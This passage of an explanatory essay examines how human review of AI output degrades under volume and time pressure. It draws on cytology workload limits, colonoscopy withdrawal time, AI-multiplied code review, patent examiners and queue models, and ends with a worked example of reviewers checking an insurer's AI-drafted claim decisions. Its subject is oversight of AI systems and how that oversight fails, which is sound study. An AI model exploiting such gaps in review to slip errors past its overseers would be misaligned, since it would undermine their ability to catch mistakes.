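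Some of the numbers are less certain than the paper's title suggests. The rise in misses, from 11 to 21, could be due to chance (P = 0.08). The researchers report a much stronger result after tripling both counts to allow for misses that the second reader also overlooked. There probably were more misses, but tripling the counts adds no evidence about them. The 8.3% is also uncertain, because the paper gives 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107 (9.7%), while the three technologists' counts add up to 267 (8.6%). Using 267, the fall from 10.4% is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the paper reports.

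Tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, support the technologists' account. Among slides they called slightly abnormal, the share that tested positive for high-risk HPV rose from about 48% to about 58%, as would be expected if they had started to pass over doubtful cases and report only the more obvious ones. The low-prevalence effect involves a similar shift in criterion, but here the cause was speed.

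The study had no control group, and it can't separate less time per slide from fewer full readings. The distinction may not matter in practice, because people who have to go faster leave out work that nobody will notice is missing that day.

Other work supports this. Elsheikh (2015), a summary of the evidence for pathologists, describes a review by Renshaw and Elsheikh that distinguishes three ranges of workload, counting every slide as one. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the ThinPrep software helped technologists find more high-grade lesions. Above 103, it no longer did. A second study by Levi and colleagues, also with three technologists, found similar effects with the FocalPoint system. Elsheikh took part in all three pieces of research, so they are less independent than they look. His summary also calls the rise in misses statistically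 significant, although his own paper doesn't show that.

The researchers' fastest pace would still be legal. If a fifth of the slides are read in full, 118 slides count as about 83 under the FDA's 2010 method, well below the limit of 100.

### The professional society's answer

The American Society of Cytopathology published stricter recommendations in September 2011. A laboratory's technologists should average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count. They should read cervical slides for at most seven hours of an eight-hour shift and take breaks without working through them. Elsheikh (2012), who presented the recommendations to a federal advisory committee, also lists recommendations on how researchers should measure workload and how laboratories should adjust it for the share of abnormal slides.

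When technologists read 20% of slides in full, a count of 70 allows 100 actual slides, or 4.2 minutes per slide over seven hours. At their usual speed, the three technologists in Indianapolis would have reached a count of about 66, so the recommended average is close to what they found comfortable.

The society also recommended that technologists read at least 15% of slides in full, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal slides if that is higher. This minimum stops a technologist from using the counting method to raise her allowance by skipping full readings. But it could make her read a few obviously normal slides in full to reach the minimum, just as a required override rate could make reviewers reject good items. Unlike an override rate, the rule calls for a thorough look and leaves her free to reach any conclusion.

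The society's figures are advice, and the federal maximum is still 100.

### Reading an AI's selection on a screen

The half-slide count now also applies to AI. In January 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius system for reading smears on a computer screen. A scanner photographs the whole slide, and an AI model picks out the cells and clusters it classifies as most relevant. The technologist sees 30 of them in a gallery and can open up to 30 more. She can also move around the image of the whole slide, and if she is unsure she has to examine the glass slide itself.

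Hologic's instructions, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), require technologists to look at every image in the gallery because the images are not ordered by importance. Each review counts as half a slide, so a technologist may do 200 reviews a day, at an average of 2.4 minutes each.

Hologic compared the system with ordinary microscope reading in a trial at four US laboratories. Twelve pairs, each of a technologist and a pathologist, read their laboratory's share of 1,994 slides with both methods.

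| | Microscope | AI gallery |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade lesions and cancers graded as such | 74.0% | 81.5% |
| High-grade lesions called normal | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Readings of cancer slides called normal | 1 of 96 | 4 of 96 |
| Normal slides graded as a low-grade lesion or worse | 1.8% | 3.3% |

The improvement in sensitivity in the first row is real, but it came from grading lesions more accurately once readers had noticed something was wrong. Readers still called a high-grade lesion normal in 23 of 762 readings with each method. The higher sensitivity also came with more false alarms. The difference in missed cancers is too small to mean much.

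The averages also combine very different results from individual laboratories. With the AI, the share of high-grade lesions and cancers graded correctly rose from 54% to 84% at one laboratory and fell from 87% to 77% at another. All the readers used the microscope first and the AI last, with at least two weeks in between, so practice may also have contributed to the results.

The trial's findings on review time seem to contradict the Indianapolis study. The technologists' median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and a technologist's speed had practically no relationship to the share of abnormal slides she caught. The fastest caught 92.3% and the slowest 98.0%, but the slowest also wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the normal slides. The FDA concluded that review time did not appear to affect performance.

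This doesn't show that a laboratory can safely ask its technologists to go faster. The trial compared different technologists, each working at her own speed, and some may be fast because they are good. In Indianapolis, the same people sped up because someone asked them to. Twelve readers are also too few to rule out a moderate relationship between speed and accuracy. Between 31% and 39% of the trial's slides were abnormal, several times the share in the Indianapolis laboratory, so the trial hardly tested what happens when abnormal slides are rare and the reader has seen two hundred slides that day.

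The AI seldom fails to show the evidence. In a smaller test with 30 abnormal slides, the technologists found at least one abnormal image in the gallery every time, though they found an image that looked like cancer in only 92% of their readings of slides with cancer. Elsheikh similarly says that most misses with the older imaging systems happened when the abnormality was in one of the selected fields and the technologist failed to recognise it. More time helps prevent such misses only if the technologist uses it to look again at something doubtful.

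Hologic's sales page *Genius Digital Diagnostics System* advertises about 50% less review time per case and mentions that the half-slide count raises the potential workload. A laboratory could use the saved time to check doubtful cases more thoroughly. If it doubles the number of cases instead, its technologists are as busy as before, and any error in how the half-slide was calculated reduces the attention they can give each case.

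### Withdrawal time in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the colon, then draws it slowly back while inspecting the wall. *Withdrawal time* is how long the second part takes, normally excluding time spent removing growths. Many of these growths, called polyps, are harmless, but one type, adenomas, can turn into cancer. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed, so hospitals track the share of patients in whom she finds at least one.

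In 2006 Barclay and colleagues compared experienced doctors in one practice. Those who withdrew the camera more slowly found adenomas in a larger share of their patients. The study helped make six minutes the usual benchmark for withdrawal time.

*Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* later repeated the finding on a larger scale, in 31,780 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 7.7% of the fastest quarter of examinations and 36.5% of the slowest quarter. After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and bowel cleanliness, each extra minute of withdrawal time was associated with 14% higher odds of finding an adenoma. The study's model predicts detection rates of 13.6% at six minutes, 21.0% at eight and 28.2% at ten.

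Those predictions are higher than a 14% increase in the odds per minute would give. Starting from 13.6%, that increase gives about 17% at eight minutes and 21% at ten. The predictions presumably come from a model in which the effect of a minute isn't constant, so the estimated size of the benefit depends on the model.

A bigger problem is that the listed adjustments don't account for differences between doctors. A doctor who takes ten minutes may also be better trained, look behind more folds in the bowel wall, and wash away fluid that hides a polyp. If so, her colleague wouldn't match her results just by taking ten minutes. Finding something can also lengthen the inspection, because the doctor stops to examine it.

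Kashiwagi, Inoue and colleagues (2017), in *Polyp detection rate in transverse and sigmoid colon significantly increases*, reduced this second problem by studying 880 health-check colonoscopies in which doctors removed nothing and took no samples. Doctors still found more polyps in the transverse and sigmoid colon when withdrawal took longer. Polyp removal is therefore less likely to explain the whole relationship, but the study doesn't rule out differences between doctors.

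*Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* reports that leading professional societies recommend at least six minutes for inspecting the colon, and says that difficult cases may need more. American societies have since asked for a longer average.

### Enforcing the minimum

Sawhney and colleagues reported in 2008 on a hospital that tried to find more polyps by making all its endoscopists slow down. It introduced a minimum withdrawal time and tracked how often they met it. Compliance rose, but the endoscopists didn't find more polyps.

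The longer minimum time may have failed to raise detection for several reasons. A doctor can withdraw the camera at her old speed and wait near the end, or spend the extra minute on a stretch she has already inspected well. The doctors who had to change most to comply may also have known least about how to use the time. There was no comparison group, so something else could have reduced detection over the same period and hidden a benefit. But judged by compliance alone, the policy looked like a complete success, and without the polyp counts the hospital would have gone on believing it was one.

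In the same year, Barclay and colleagues reported better results when doctors used a timer and also agreed on how to inspect the colon during that time. Detection rose compared with an earlier period. As in Sawhney's study, this was a before-and-after comparison, and the doctors knew that someone was counting, which may have helped by itself. The study can't show how much the timer contributed. Most plausibly, a timer helps people who have specific tasks to do in the time it measures.

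A randomised trial by Zhao and colleagues gives the best evidence that a longer withdrawal can itself improve detection. The trial assigned patients to a withdrawal of at least nine minutes or at least six, and doctors found adenomas in more of the nine-minute group. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* also describes gains from extending withdrawal to nine minutes, especially in the part of the colon furthest from the rectum and among less experienced doctors.

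The two studies tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one from Sawhney's hospital. Doctors who join a trial about looking longer know what the extra minutes are for, whereas staff who get a new minimum from management may learn only that they have to record a certain number of minutes. A company that introduces a minimum review time usually does so as a management requirement, and its results may look better during the trial period than in the years that follow.

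Gong and colleagues tried monitoring the inspection instead of the total time. In their randomised trial, published in 2020, software used the camera image to measure how fast the doctor was withdrawing the scope, and warned her when she moved too quickly or seemed to have skipped part of the wall. Doctors with this help found adenomas in more patients than those without it. The trial tested the warnings together, so it can't show whether speed or coverage mattered more. Still, a doctor can't satisfy this kind of software by pausing at the end, because it responds while she is passing over the part she might miss.

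These studies suggest that differences between fast and slow reviewers don't reliably predict what happens when people are made to change speed. Slower colonoscopists found more, but a rule that made colonoscopists slower didn't necessarily help. Pressure to go faster seems to have done harm in Indianapolis, even though the slower technologists in Hologic's trial caught no more than the faster ones. A manager can compare dwell time with catch rates across her staff to see how her fast and slow reviewers differ, but to learn what a time rule would do, she has to introduce it for some of them and count the errors they catch.

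### From looking to checking

More time helps a colonoscopist partly because she can look behind more folds, and an adenoma usually looks different from the tissue around it once it is in view. A clerk can see all of a proposed payment at a glance, but a wrong account number looks just like a right one. An extra minute therefore probably helps the clerk less than the colonoscopist, unless the clerk uses it to check the scanned invoice.

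Reviewing a long AI-drafted document is a little more like inspecting a colon, because a reviewer can skip parts of it, and she certainly hasn't checked a page she skipped. Software could record which pages and source documents she opened and warn her about the rest before she approves, much as Gong's system warns about skipped stretches of bowel. The comparison is limited, though, because a doctor is usually watching as the camera passes slowly over the bowel wall, while a page may be open without anyone reading it. The record also wouldn't reveal what the text left out.

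Reading smears resembles reviewing AI output more than colonoscopy does. Like a reviewer of AI output, the technologist at a Genius screen depends on a machine's selection and tends to err by misjudging what she sees. But she has trained for years on a narrow task with agreed categories, and a biopsy can later show whether she was right about a serious lesion. Someone who approves an AI's answer to a customer complaint may never learn whether it was wrong, and two competent colleagues might disagree about it.

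For that reason, the parts of the cytology rules that deal with errors are easier to borrow than the 4.8 minutes. The five-year look-back would suit an accounts department well. When a supplier reports a payment that went to the wrong account, the company could re-check earlier approved payments to that supplier and a sample of others that the same clerk approved in the same week. If the company weights payments differently in the clerk's daily limit, it should set the weights before she opens the payments, for example by counting every payment to a new bank account as one and a half. Otherwise she will be tempted, like the technologists, to stay within her limit by deciding that a payment doesn't need a closer look.

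## Code review when AI multiplies the volume

AI has multiplied the number of code changes that software teams must review, but teams usually have no equivalent of the cytology laboratory's daily limit, so one person may approve any number of changes. A developer who wants to change a shared program opens a *pull request*, which shows her colleagues the lines she has added and removed. A colleague can comment on the lines, ask for changes or approve. Merging the request makes the change part of the program.

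Many teams require a colleague to decide whether to approve each change before it can be merged. This decision covers a finished piece of work, unlike the permission prompts that interrupt a coding agent at each command. Teams usually set no minimum review time, and a reviewer can approve a thousand changed lines with one click and no comment.

A coding agent can write a change in minutes, so a developer can open several pull requests in the time a single one used to take. Each still needs a reviewer who understands the program, and subscribing to a coding agent doesn't give a company more of those reviewers.

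### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. About 90% of requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

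More developers were also contributing, so the total number of requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reports that at one company, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target.

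Coverage fell less than depth. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% of requests to about 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume shows what happened for every 100 requests the company used to get:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
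| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two thirds more requests than before. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. Each person did the same amount of close review as before, and most of the additional requests got a silent approval or no human review, as one would expect when volume exceeds review capacity.

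The fall was partly deliberate, because the company began to approve some requests automatically. Among requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, so reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular.

### What flat revert rates miss

A *revert* is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier change broke something. As human review declined, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The merge rate also fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%.

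He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written code. In the week after merging an AI-labelled request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another request. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show that the lost reviews were worthless, because the automated reviewers may have caught the same errors, or the errors may not have surfaced yet.

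A team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, and usually only while reverting is easier than fixing it. After a few months, other code depends on the change, so a developer writes a fix instead. A security hole can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all requests. The researchers had no issue-tracker data, so they can't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

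Growth in volume can also hide defects that take months to appear. A company whose requests triple in about 13 months merges about 65% more in a given month than it did six months earlier. Suppose 3.3% of changes need reverting after six months. Those reverts come from the smaller earlier batch, so they equal only 2% of the current month's requests. If the true rate had been 2% before the growth began, a chart of each month's reverts as a share of that month's requests would show a flat line while the true rate rose by two thirds. A company can avoid this by counting each revert against the month in which it merged the original change.

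### Can automated review replace the lost reviews?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on pull requests that contained a known bug. In the public code, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and developers had found the other half after merging. The researchers didn't tell the AI reviewer that there was a bug, and they counted a success if one of its five most serious comments identified it.

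The best system, using Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those that had got through. It would therefore lose about a fifth of what human reviewers catch, but find nearly two thirds of what they miss. If human reviewers catch a share *h* of all bugs, the AI alone would catch

0.796*h* + 0.642(1 − *h*).

This is more than *h* whenever people catch less than about 76%. If they catch half, the AI alone would catch 72%, and the two together would catch 82%.

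These estimates are generous to the AI because they leave out bugs that nobody has found and come from public code that the models may have seen in training. On private code from one large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the rest of the project. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model that He and colleagues list for their study period, found only 47.7% of the bugs in the public code. Even when the AI finds a bug, someone has to read its comment and act on it. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones.

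An automated review is probably better than a silent approval by someone who hasn't read the code. But it is a poor substitute for careful human review of large changes or of changes whose effects appear elsewhere in the program, because the AI reviewers were weakest on both.

### Measuring review depth from ordinary logs

Most companies can calculate four measures of review depth from records they already keep:

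| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without comment | Silent approvals ÷ requests a person reviewed | A simple, correct change needs no comment |
| Approval time per line | Time from opening to approval ÷ changed lines | Includes time in the queue |
| Comments per change | Human comments ÷ requests, or ÷ changed lines | Counts "thanks" and orders to an AI agent |
| Any human reviewer | Requests reviewed by someone other than the author ÷ all requests | Counts a click as a review |

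The first measure depends on the denominator. At He's company, silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests but rose from about 56% to 69% of those that a person reviewed.

Approval time per line can rise, and so appear to improve, because overwhelmed reviewers leave requests waiting. If a developer opens a 60-line request at five in the afternoon and a colleague approves it in ten seconds at nine the next morning, the logged time is 16 minutes per line. At He's company, one in ten of the requests with a commented review originally took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge, rising to more than about 114 hours at the peak. The delay across all requests later fell because more of them skipped careful review.

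Comment counts are especially unreliable for AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) classified human comments on GitHub and found that 28% of those on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed check. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, the share was 26% for AI-written ones and under 2% for human-written ones. More comments may also mean worse code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code, though He and colleagues found no such increase.

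The share of requests with any human reviewer can hide a large difference in who did the reviewing. In the repositories that Duma and colleagues compared, people took part in reviewing about 30% of all AI-written requests and 31% of human-written ones. But people reviewed only 6% of the AI-written requests without AI, compared with 17% of the human-written ones.

Other studies of public code suggest that who submits the code and how much they submit may affect review as much as whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review of requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Contributors who submit unusually many requests had the lowest review rate, below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged requests that developers had written with AI help got no review or comment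 from anyone else, though some may come from small projects with nobody available to review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code got the quickest approvals, although they presumably know it least.

Asking developers how carefully they review cannot replace these measures. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust AI-written requests less than human-written ones, but they reported much the same checks for both.

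He et al. recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside output targets, and deciding in advance which requests may skip human review. It is probably most useful to compare the number of requests each reviewer receives in a month with the number she comments on. If she receives twice as many requests but still comments on only three, there is no evidence in the log that she is reviewing the additional ones in depth. The number of comments shouldn't become a personal target, though, because a reviewer could meet it by writing "looks good" on requests she hasn't read closely.

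### Patent examiners with fewer hours

He's company changed its tools, staffing and review rules at the same time, so its figures can't isolate the effect of time pressure on reviewers' decisions. Better evidence comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, analysed 1.4 million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners.

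Each promotion cuts the allotted time by roughly 10% to 15%. For applications on artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. The study compares each examiner with herself before and after promotion, so a naturally lenient examiner doesn't distort the result. The office generally assigns applications at random within a technical field, which makes it unlikely that promoted examiners receive better inventions. Examiners also wait different lengths of time for promotion, which helps separate the effect of fewer hours from that of experience.

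As examiners rose from grade 7 to grade 14, the share of applications they granted increased by 19 percentage points, or by about 11 points after a further adjustment for experience. They also contributed a smaller share of the earlier patents and publications cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. Obviousness rejections fell as a share of all rejections. Obviousness rejections take the longest to prepare because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

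An examiner who grants more patents as she gains experience might be correcting her earlier strictness rather than making mistakes. The evidence on the quality of patents granted after promotion is mixed. Owners were much less likely to pay to renew them, which suggests that they were worth less, but the number of later patents citing them didn't fall reliably.

The main rival explanation is lighter supervision, because the last two promotions let examiners sign off on more of their own work. After adjusting for experience, those two promotions account for 5.8 points of the increase but cut the hours for artificial intelligence patents by only 15%, while the earlier promotions account for 5.0 points and cut those hours by 39%. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grants also rose at the earlier promotions and that the slowest kind of rejection declined most consistently. They also found that grant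 rates jumped at a promotion and then eventually fell while examiners stayed in the same grade, which doesn't suggest growing laziness. However, in a comment to the Patent Office, they warned that separating experience from promotion is very difficult, especially in the lower grades. Less time probably makes examiners more lenient, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The rules also make approval the default, because an examiner who can't state a reason for rejection has to grant the patent. Code reviewers likewise normally approve a change when they find nothing to say. If they respond to a lack of time as examiners do, they will drop the slowest checks first, such as tracing how a change affects the rest of the program. AI reviewers are also weak at finding the bugs that tracing would catch, so human and AI reviewers could miss the same ones.

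### How a backlog makes reviewers more selective

Reviewers can become more lenient even if nobody cuts their hours, because time spent on one item delays everything behind it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this mathematically. A reviewer glances at an AI's draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An undetected error causes a loss K, and each hour of review causes a loss θ, which includes the delay to other work. Review reduces the remaining risk at a rate κ, and reviewers find the easiest errors first.

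The first moments of review reduce the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour and cost θ per hour. Review is therefore worth starting only if π is above the threshold

π\* = θ / (κK).

Above the threshold, the best review time is ln(κKπ/θ)/κ. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer passes more drafts unread and spends less time on the rest.

In the paper's example, κ and K are both 2. Drafts arrive at the same rate throughout, but risky ones become more common and need more review, which lengthens the queue. This raises θ from 0.426 to 1.316 and the threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%. The formula then gives these review times:

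| Estimated risk of an error | Shorter queue | Longer queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 19 minutes | None |
| 50% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |

More volume has a similar effect. In the model, waiting time grows with *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time reviewers are busy. This factor is 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, so the same extra minute of review causes much more delay when reviewers are busier.

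The reviewer in this model is already making the best use of too little time, so telling her to be more careful won't help much unless she also gets fewer items or more hours. A real reviewer may do worse, because colleagues complain to her about delays while someone else repairs the bugs. If she counts only half of K, her threshold doubles. Skipping reviews can also lengthen the queue, because some of the missed errors come back to the same people as repair work.

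Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit the model to data from a real workplace. They treat reviewers as a single pool, although in practice a few senior people are often the bottleneck. The model also depends on reviewers recognising risk at a glance, which is hard when AI-written code looks polished whether or not it works.

The rise in silent approvals at He's company fits the model, but it could also mean that reviewers had stopped expecting errors. A company could tell the difference by tracking comments on routine changes separately from comments on risky ones, such as changes to payment code. Reviewers who are choosing sensibly will mostly stop commenting on the routine changes, while those who have stopped reading will comment less on both.

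## Building and testing the controls: a worked example

Suppose a home insurer uses an AI system to draft decisions on household claims, such as a broken window or a burst pipe. The system reads the claim form, photographs, repair invoice and policy, then proposes to pay the claim in full, pay part of it or refuse it. It drafts 400 decisions a day. Three reviewers each have six hours a day to check them, a total of 1,080 minutes, or 2.7 minutes per claim. A careful review takes six minutes on average, so the team can properly check 180 claims a day, or 45%. The company's figures are invented.

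A reviewer currently has to approve every draft. The log shows 400 decisions a day, each with a name and a time, and about two overrides.

### What two overrides a day mean

The company can't judge the override rate without knowing how often the AI is wrong. To find out, it asks an experienced claims handler from outside the team to decide 200 randomly chosen claims without seeing the AI's drafts. Her decision differs in substance from the AI's on 10 of them, or 5%. At that rate, about 20 of each day's 400 drafts are wrong. The reviewers override two drafts a day, so they catch at most 2 of those 20 errors, or 10%.

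Because the audit covered only 200 claims, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7% to 9%. But even at 2.7%, about 11 drafts a day would be wrong and the catch rate could not exceed 18%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists this comparison between the override rate and the measured error rate among its oversight indicators. The comparison can expose bad reviewing but cannot confirm that reviewing is good, since 20 overrides a day could mean that reviewers caught every error or that they rejected 20 good drafts.

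### How long a check should take

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint from October 2026, gives a formula for the checking time that wastes the fewest minutes overall:

V\* = κ ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R).

- V\* is the best number of minutes to spend checking one draft.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- q is the share of drafts that are wrong.
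- R is the number of minutes it takes to fix an error the reviewer finds.
- c is the number of minutes someone loses later if the error gets through.
- q† is the error rate below which checking costs more time than it saves.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

At the start of a check, each minute has about a q/κ chance of finding an error, and finding one saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q(c − R)/κ is more than one, that is, if q is above q†. The longer the reviewer looks without finding an error, the less likely it is that one remains. She should stop when another minute of checking would save, on average, less than a minute of later work.

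In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so an error that gets through takes ten hours to fix. That makes q† 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is about 12 minutes a claim, and the insurer would need nearly 14 reviewers.

In the model, a reviewer who follows the formula lets through the same share of wrong drafts, q†, as long as the error rate is above q†. A better AI saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, because she checks less.

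It also shows how much time is lost by trusting the AI too much. If the reviewer thinks 1% of drafts are wrong when 10% are, she checks for less than a minute instead of 12. Her time per draft looks excellent, but each draft takes 33.5 more minutes in total once someone has dealt with the extra errors. If she instead thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is, she wastes only about seven minutes.

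The formula makes the strong assumptions that a draft has at most one error that matters and that a corrected draft is sound. It also assumes that the chance of missing an error shrinks at a constant rate as the reviewer checks. The reviewer is assumed to commit to a fixed checking time, raise no false alarms, and care as much about other people's lost minutes as about her own. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, since a reviewer seldom has to clean up what she missed. With other detection curves the logarithmic form no longer holds, but trusting the AI too much still makes the work quicker and worse, or at best no better.

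Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. A language model checked financial briefs containing planted errors and could look up each figure in the source. When it knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine of the figures. In another test, 30% of the briefs were wrong. When the model was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The tests used only one model, and its instructions specified the costs.

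For the insurer, the formula is more useful for comparing types of claim than for setting exact review times. The hard part is estimating c. With κ at 5 and R at 10, eight minutes is the right review time for drafts that are wrong 10% of the time if a missed error does as much harm as losing a little over four hours. If the company thinks a wrongly refused claim does its customer and its complaints staff much more harm than that, eight minutes is too short.

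### Cutting volume, hiring or sampling

The outside audit also gave rough error rates for different types of draft:

| Type of draft | Per day | Careful review | Wrong per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in full, up to $200 | 300 | 5 min | 9 |
| Refusal or reduced payment | 60 | 8 min | 6 |
| Payment in full, above $200 | 40 | 10.5 min | 5 |

The company could cut the AI's output to the 180 drafts a day that its reviewers can check. But customers would still make 400 claims a day, so the other 220 would have to wait or go to staff who decide them without a draft, which takes longer. Cutting volume suits optional work, such as AI-written marketing emails or minor code improvements.

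It could also hire. Careful review of everything takes 2,400 minutes a day, which needs seven reviewers instead of three.

Or it could leave some drafts unreviewed and say so. The table below applies Lijo's detection curve to three ways of using the existing 1,080 minutes, assuming an error takes five minutes to find on average in any type of claim.

| How the reviewers spend the day | Errors found, of 20 | Errors missed in refusals and large payments, of 11 |
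|---|---|---|
| 2.7 minutes on every draft | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| 6 minutes on 180 drafts chosen at random | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Careful review of every refusal and large payment, and of 31 random small payments | 9.8 | 1.8 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than auditing a sample of low-risk ones. In this model, a quick look at everything catches more errors than careful review of a random 45%, because reviewers find errors fastest in the first minutes of a check. But if they need two minutes to open the documents before they can find anything, careful review of the random sample catches about 5 errors, against 2.6 for the quick look. The plan that concentrates on refusals and large payments does best in both cases. All these figures assume that reviewers search for the whole time, which the present team clearly doesn't, given its two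 overrides a day.

Under this plan, about 269 small payments a day go out without review. Four more reviewers could check them all. At $40 an hour for an eight-hour day, they would cost $1,280 a day and find about five wrong payments, or roughly $250 per error. That is a bad use of money if the average overpayment is $50. Adding one reviewer for refusals would be a much better use, because for $320 a day she could check 45 refusals and stop three or four wrong ones. The company should hire that reviewer if refusals increase.

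The formula gives the same result for the small payments. At $40 an hour, $50 is worth 75 minutes, which puts q† at 7.7%, well above their 3% error rate. The sample is meant to show whether that rate has changed.

Lijo recommends that reviewers stop checking a type of draft only after they have audited about 3/q† drafts and found no errors. That means 352 clean drafts if the threshold q† is 0.85%, but only 38 if it is 7.7%. Even the 38-draft test is too strict for the insurer, because an AI that is wrong 3% of the time would fail it about two times in three, despite being well under the 7.7% threshold. It is better to estimate the error rate from a larger sample. If reviewers find 19 wrong payments in a month's sample of 620, the true rate is probably between 2.0% and 4.7%, or up to about 6% if they miss a quarter of the errors.

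The company would have to repeat these calculations if it replaced the AI system, even with an equally accurate one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 400 drafts a day, the difference would be about 38 reviews.

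### The decision record

For every draft that a person reviews, the insurer keeps a record with five parts:

| Part | What it contains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence opened | The documents and pages the reviewer opened, logged by the software | Approvals without a look at the invoice or photographs |
| Decision | Accept, edit, reject or escalate, with any changes | Reviewers who never change anything |
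| Reason | The policy clause and the fact in the file that settles the claim | Reasons that don't match the file |
| Time | When the reviewer opened the claim and decided, and how long it was the active window | Rushed approvals and claims left open in the background |
| Version approved | A code computed from the exact letter and amount, which changes if anyone alters them | Letters or payments changed after approval |

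Reviewers must give a reason for accepting as well as for rejecting, so neither choice is easier. The reason has to name a specific fact because a reviewer's general sense of having checked is unreliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some had run generic checks that could not have exposed it, and others had misread evidence of it.

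Logging which evidence reviewers open is worthwhile for a similar reason. In Lijo's main test of misplaced trust, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error. The 16 errors it missed all came from reviews in which it never looked up such a line. People are less reliable than that even with the right page open, but they can't check an amount against an invoice they haven't opened.

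For payments above $200, the software hides the AI's amount until the reviewer types in the amount from the invoice. This is a cognitive forcing function, and it adds little work because she has to read the invoice anyway. The company can then count how often her amount differed from the AI's.

Nobody may bulk-approve refusals, reduced payments or large payments. For small payments, the head of claims signs a rule in advance that lets the software pay claims of up to $200 in full, with a limit on the daily total. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls such a rule an *action envelope* and recommends it for actions that can be undone within a tolerable time. Payments are hard to recover from customers, though, so the insurer relies on the $200 cap to limit its losses. A reviewer's name appears only on claims she has reviewed, so the record for these payments shows the rule, who signed it, and that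 no one reviewed the claim.

### Setting the floor

To set a minimum review time, the company needs to know how quickly someone can do the review properly. It gives its reviewers 100 past refusals whose correct outcome it has confirmed, some with errors in the draft, and asks them to work without a time target. It keeps only the times of reviews that reached the right decision and in which the reviewer opened the necessary documents. It sets the minimum at the time that 95% of these reviews exceed. For refusals this might be three minutes, even though the average is eight. The company repeats the test for the other types, and the minimum for a small payment might be a minute and a half.

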